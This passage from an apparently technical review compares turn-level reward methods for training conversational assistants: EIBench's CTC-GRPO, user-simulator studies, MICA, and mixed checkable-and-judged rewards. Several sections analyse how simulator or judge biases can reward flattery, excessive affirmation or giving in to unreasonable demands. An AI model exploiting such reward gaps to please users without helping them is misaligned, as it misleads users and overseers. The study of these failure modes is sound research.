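Another possible source is the user's reaction. In Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, a language model plays a user and keeps two numbers between 0 and 100: *a* for negative emotion and *t* for the user's trust in the assistant and willingness to engage with it. After each reply, the simulator writes a short explanation, updates both numbers and continues the conversation. The reward for a turn is

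$$r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta t}{100}$$

The benchmark has 2,222 scenarios. In each one, the assistant has to comfort someone, stay firm under pressure, make up for its own mistake or start a friendly conversation. A final score compares the user's state at the end with a good and a bad result for that scenario.

The training method, CTC-GRPO, uses the final score to calculate an advantage for the whole conversation. To get each turn's advantage, it then adds 15 times the difference between that turn's reward and the conversation's average turn reward. These additions sum to zero, so they shift credit between turns without changing the average advantage.

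Suppose a user is angry because the assistant gave her the wrong oven temperature and her loaf burned. Her negative emotion score starts at 80 and her relationship score at 20. The last column shows what happens if the simulator responds too warmly to praise, so that the second reply lowers her negative emotion by 8 points instead of raising it by 4.

| Reply | Change in emotion | Change in relationship | Turn reward | Added credit | Added credit if praise works too well |
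|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the mistake | −10 | +6 | 0.08 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Praises her baking instincts | +4 | −2 | −0.03 | −1.35 | −0.75 |
| Explains how to save the next loaf | −16 | +10 | 0.13 | +1.05 | +0.75 |

The 12-point error makes praise look less harmful and removes all the added credit from the honest admission. It also improves the final state, raising the final score from 0.45 to 0.57 if a good result means reaching 30 for emotion and 50 for the relationship. When other conversations in the group contain no such praise, the whole conversation also gains an advantage.

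Turn rewards made a large difference in training. Qwen3-8B started with an average score of −22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. Training with the final score alone raised it to −4.9, adding turn rewards without subtracting their average raised it to +10.0, and the full method raised it to +22.4.

### Does the simulator have a judge's taste?

A language model that updates a user's mood is still judging the assistant's reply, but from the user's point of view. Each simulated user's background, goal and rules constrain that judgment. When the assistant had to resist pressure, all 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the user worse off on average, so the simulator doesn't simply reward polite language.

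But the simulator's preferences clearly affect the scores. Qwen3-Max, the simulator used for training, ranked its own model third, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked that model eleventh. DeepSeek ranked itself second, and Qwen3-Max ranked it tenth.

The scores of the trained models also depended on the simulator.

| Model | Before → after, training simulator | Before → after, DeepSeek simulator |
|---|---|---|
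| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 → +22.4 | −23.7 → +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 → +28.7 | +5.8 → +18.9 |

The smaller model kept most of its gain when the simulator changed, but the larger one kept only about half. The trained 32-billion-parameter model beat all 15 existing models with the training simulator, but seven of them beat it with DeepSeek as the simulator. The smaller model's drop was largest in scenarios that call for comfort or rapport. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two simulators weigh warmth differently.

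They also collected more than 4,000 choices from people who talked to pairs of the existing models. When each simulator's own model was left out, the simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with people's rankings. People rated Gemini models more highly than the simulators did, apparently because Gemini often spoke as if it and the user were solving the problem together. This test covered existing models, so it didn't measure whether people prefer the trained ones.

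An assistant can also please a user without helping them. Neither the turn reward nor the final score has a separate term for staying firm. An assistant that gives in to an unreasonable demand may calm the user down, and only the simulator's instructions keep it from being rewarded for doing so. Training raised the smaller model's score in these scenarios from −21.4 to +0.2, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the model became more tactful or gave in more often.

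The choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps real people, even when a separate judge supplies the reward. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and rubric but different simulated users. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to act like a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had written to chatbots. The judges gave one score per conversation, so the study did not test turn-level credit.

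In conversations with the role-playing simulator, training raised the assistant's reward from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but this produced no detectable benefit for people. The 283 participants, who each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's only 50.6% of the time. Changing only the simulator did produce a detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

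Models that role-play users tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real users, so an assistant trained with them may never learn to handle vague or frustrated messages. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, giving the role-playing models varied personalities helped, but using a larger model didn't. Fine-tuned user simulators did improve with size.

Participants in Suh and colleagues' study often called the assistant trained on role-play stiff and full of bullet points, and described the other assistant as more natural and personal. These comments suggest that a simulator can influence style even when the judges stay the same. They don't measure this influence, though, and one participant preferred the other assistant partly for its bold headings.

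### Counting a reply's later effects

A reply can also help several turns after it appears. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, combine immediate and later effects in emotional-support conversations. An LLM judge estimates how far the user is from having three needs met: being understood, feeling comforted and feeling able to act. The immediate reward *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reduction in that distance after a reply. The *return* adds the rewards that follow, with less weight on distant ones:

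$$R_t = r_t + 0.95\,r_{t+1} + 0.95^2\,r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the distance starts at 10 and three replies bring it to 9, 9 and 5, the immediate rewards are 1, 0 and 4. The second reply, perhaps a question about what happened, has an immediate reward of 0 but a return of 3.8, because the next reply helped a great deal.

The method samples four conversations per scenario. It compares each turn's return with the returns at the same turn number in the other conversations, and each turn's immediate reward with those of all turns in the group. It then averages the two normalised values to get the advantage. By the tenth turn, however, the four conversations may have diverged, so a reply can still get credit because earlier replies made the user easier to help.

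MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations, from 15.7 to 58.2. Plain GRPO, which summed the same judge's turn scores over each conversation, reached 28.2, so MICA's gain over GRPO comes from how it assigns credit. MICA scored 50.8 when it used only immediate effects and 54.5 when it used only returns.

The training environment was adapted from EMPA, and the gains on two other benchmarks were below three points. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user and judged the replies on EMPA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged one of the other two benchmarks, and the remaining one was multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings. In the later human evaluation of CARE, annotators chose MICA's replies about as often as those of RLVER, which scores whole conversations.

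MICA's turn rewards still depend on the judge's opinion, since the judge scores every reply. Training with two other judges changed the final EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so the gains are unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge. They could still come from a preference the judges share.

In one published sample, a user celebrates learning to parallel park, and the trained model affirms her in all 12 replies, telling her three times that she has found her own rhythm. The judge gives 11 of the replies the same positive score. Affirmation suits a happy user, but these scores don't reflect any loss of value from repetition.

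### Checkable facts and a judge for the rest

Training can also use a judge only for what a program can't check. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering a question. A program compares the final answer with the correct one. For earlier turns, a judge that knows the answer adds 0.3 if the search found something useful. It also adds 0.1 for the correct format or subtracts 0.2 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.1 for every search so far.

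The main comparison used PPO on seven sets of questions. The agent got an average of 43.2% right when rewarded only for the final answer and 44.7% when rewarded at each turn. A version that merged turn and final rewards into one number did slightly worse than both, but it came from an earlier paper and used a program instead of this judge to check searches. Comparing it with the other two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of placing rewards at individual turns.

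In a simpler two-turn experiment with GRPO, programs checked everything, including whether the search worked and whether the results contained the answer. With turn-level credit, 50.1% of answers were correct, compared with 33.5% when the rewards were merged.

Wei and colleagues also split conversations into separate turns and trained on each as an independent example. Accuracy fell to 29.3%, although the agent often earned high rewards for its intermediate turns. Dialogue training that scores turns separately may likewise produce high turn scores without good results. However, splitting the conversations itself lowered accuracy, which was only 33.5% even when the reward came from the final answer.

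Tan and colleagues found that attaching a judge's scores to individual turns made PPO unstable for their retail agent, while Wei and colleagues found that doing so made training more stable than rewarding the final answer alone. Perhaps this is because a judge can more easily tell whether a search result helps answer a known question than whether a reply to a customer was right.

In ordinary conversation, a program could check an oven temperature or whether the assistant repeated a question, but tone would still need a judge. Giving the judge a small weight protects against its biases less than it seems to. If checkable facts make up 90% of the reward, the judge's bonus of 0.1 for affirmation shrinks to 0.01. But if all eight replies about the bread dough pass the checks, only the judge's score varies between them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the reduction.

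Zhu and colleagues reduce this effect by never dividing by a standard deviation below 0.1. In the bread example, the advantages would shrink from ±1 to ±0.05. Without this minimum, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 14.4 instead of 22.4.

### Outcomes, simulators and style

| Method | Does it need a trustworthy final outcome? | Does it need a simulated user? | What do the results show about style? |
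|---|---|---|---|
| ITPO | Yes, all turn credit comes from it | Yes, in all three tasks | Fewer tokens than with a judge in some tasks |
| CTC-GRPO (EIBench) | Yes, but the simulator supplies it | Yes, for the conversation and the reward | Higher scores only |
| MICA | No, but it needs reliable turn scores | Yes | Higher scores only |
| Checkable and judged rewards (Wei and colleagues) | Yes, a known correct answer | No, the agent uses a search engine | More correct answers and better formatting |

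For tasks with a checkable result, ITPO and mixed rewards depend least on a judge's opinion. For emotional support, which has no such result, CTC-GRPO and MICA still depend on a language model's opinion of how the user feels.

None of the four studies shows that its trained model flatters less or relies less on headings than a comparable judge-trained one. ITPO's token counts come closest, but they measure only length. The most direct human evidence that avoiding a judge helps with style is still Gandhi and colleagues' single-turn experiment, which trained a model on the log-probability of human replies. That method needs neither a final outcome nor a simulated user, but it teaches a model to reply as people do, which isn't always what someone wants from an assistant.
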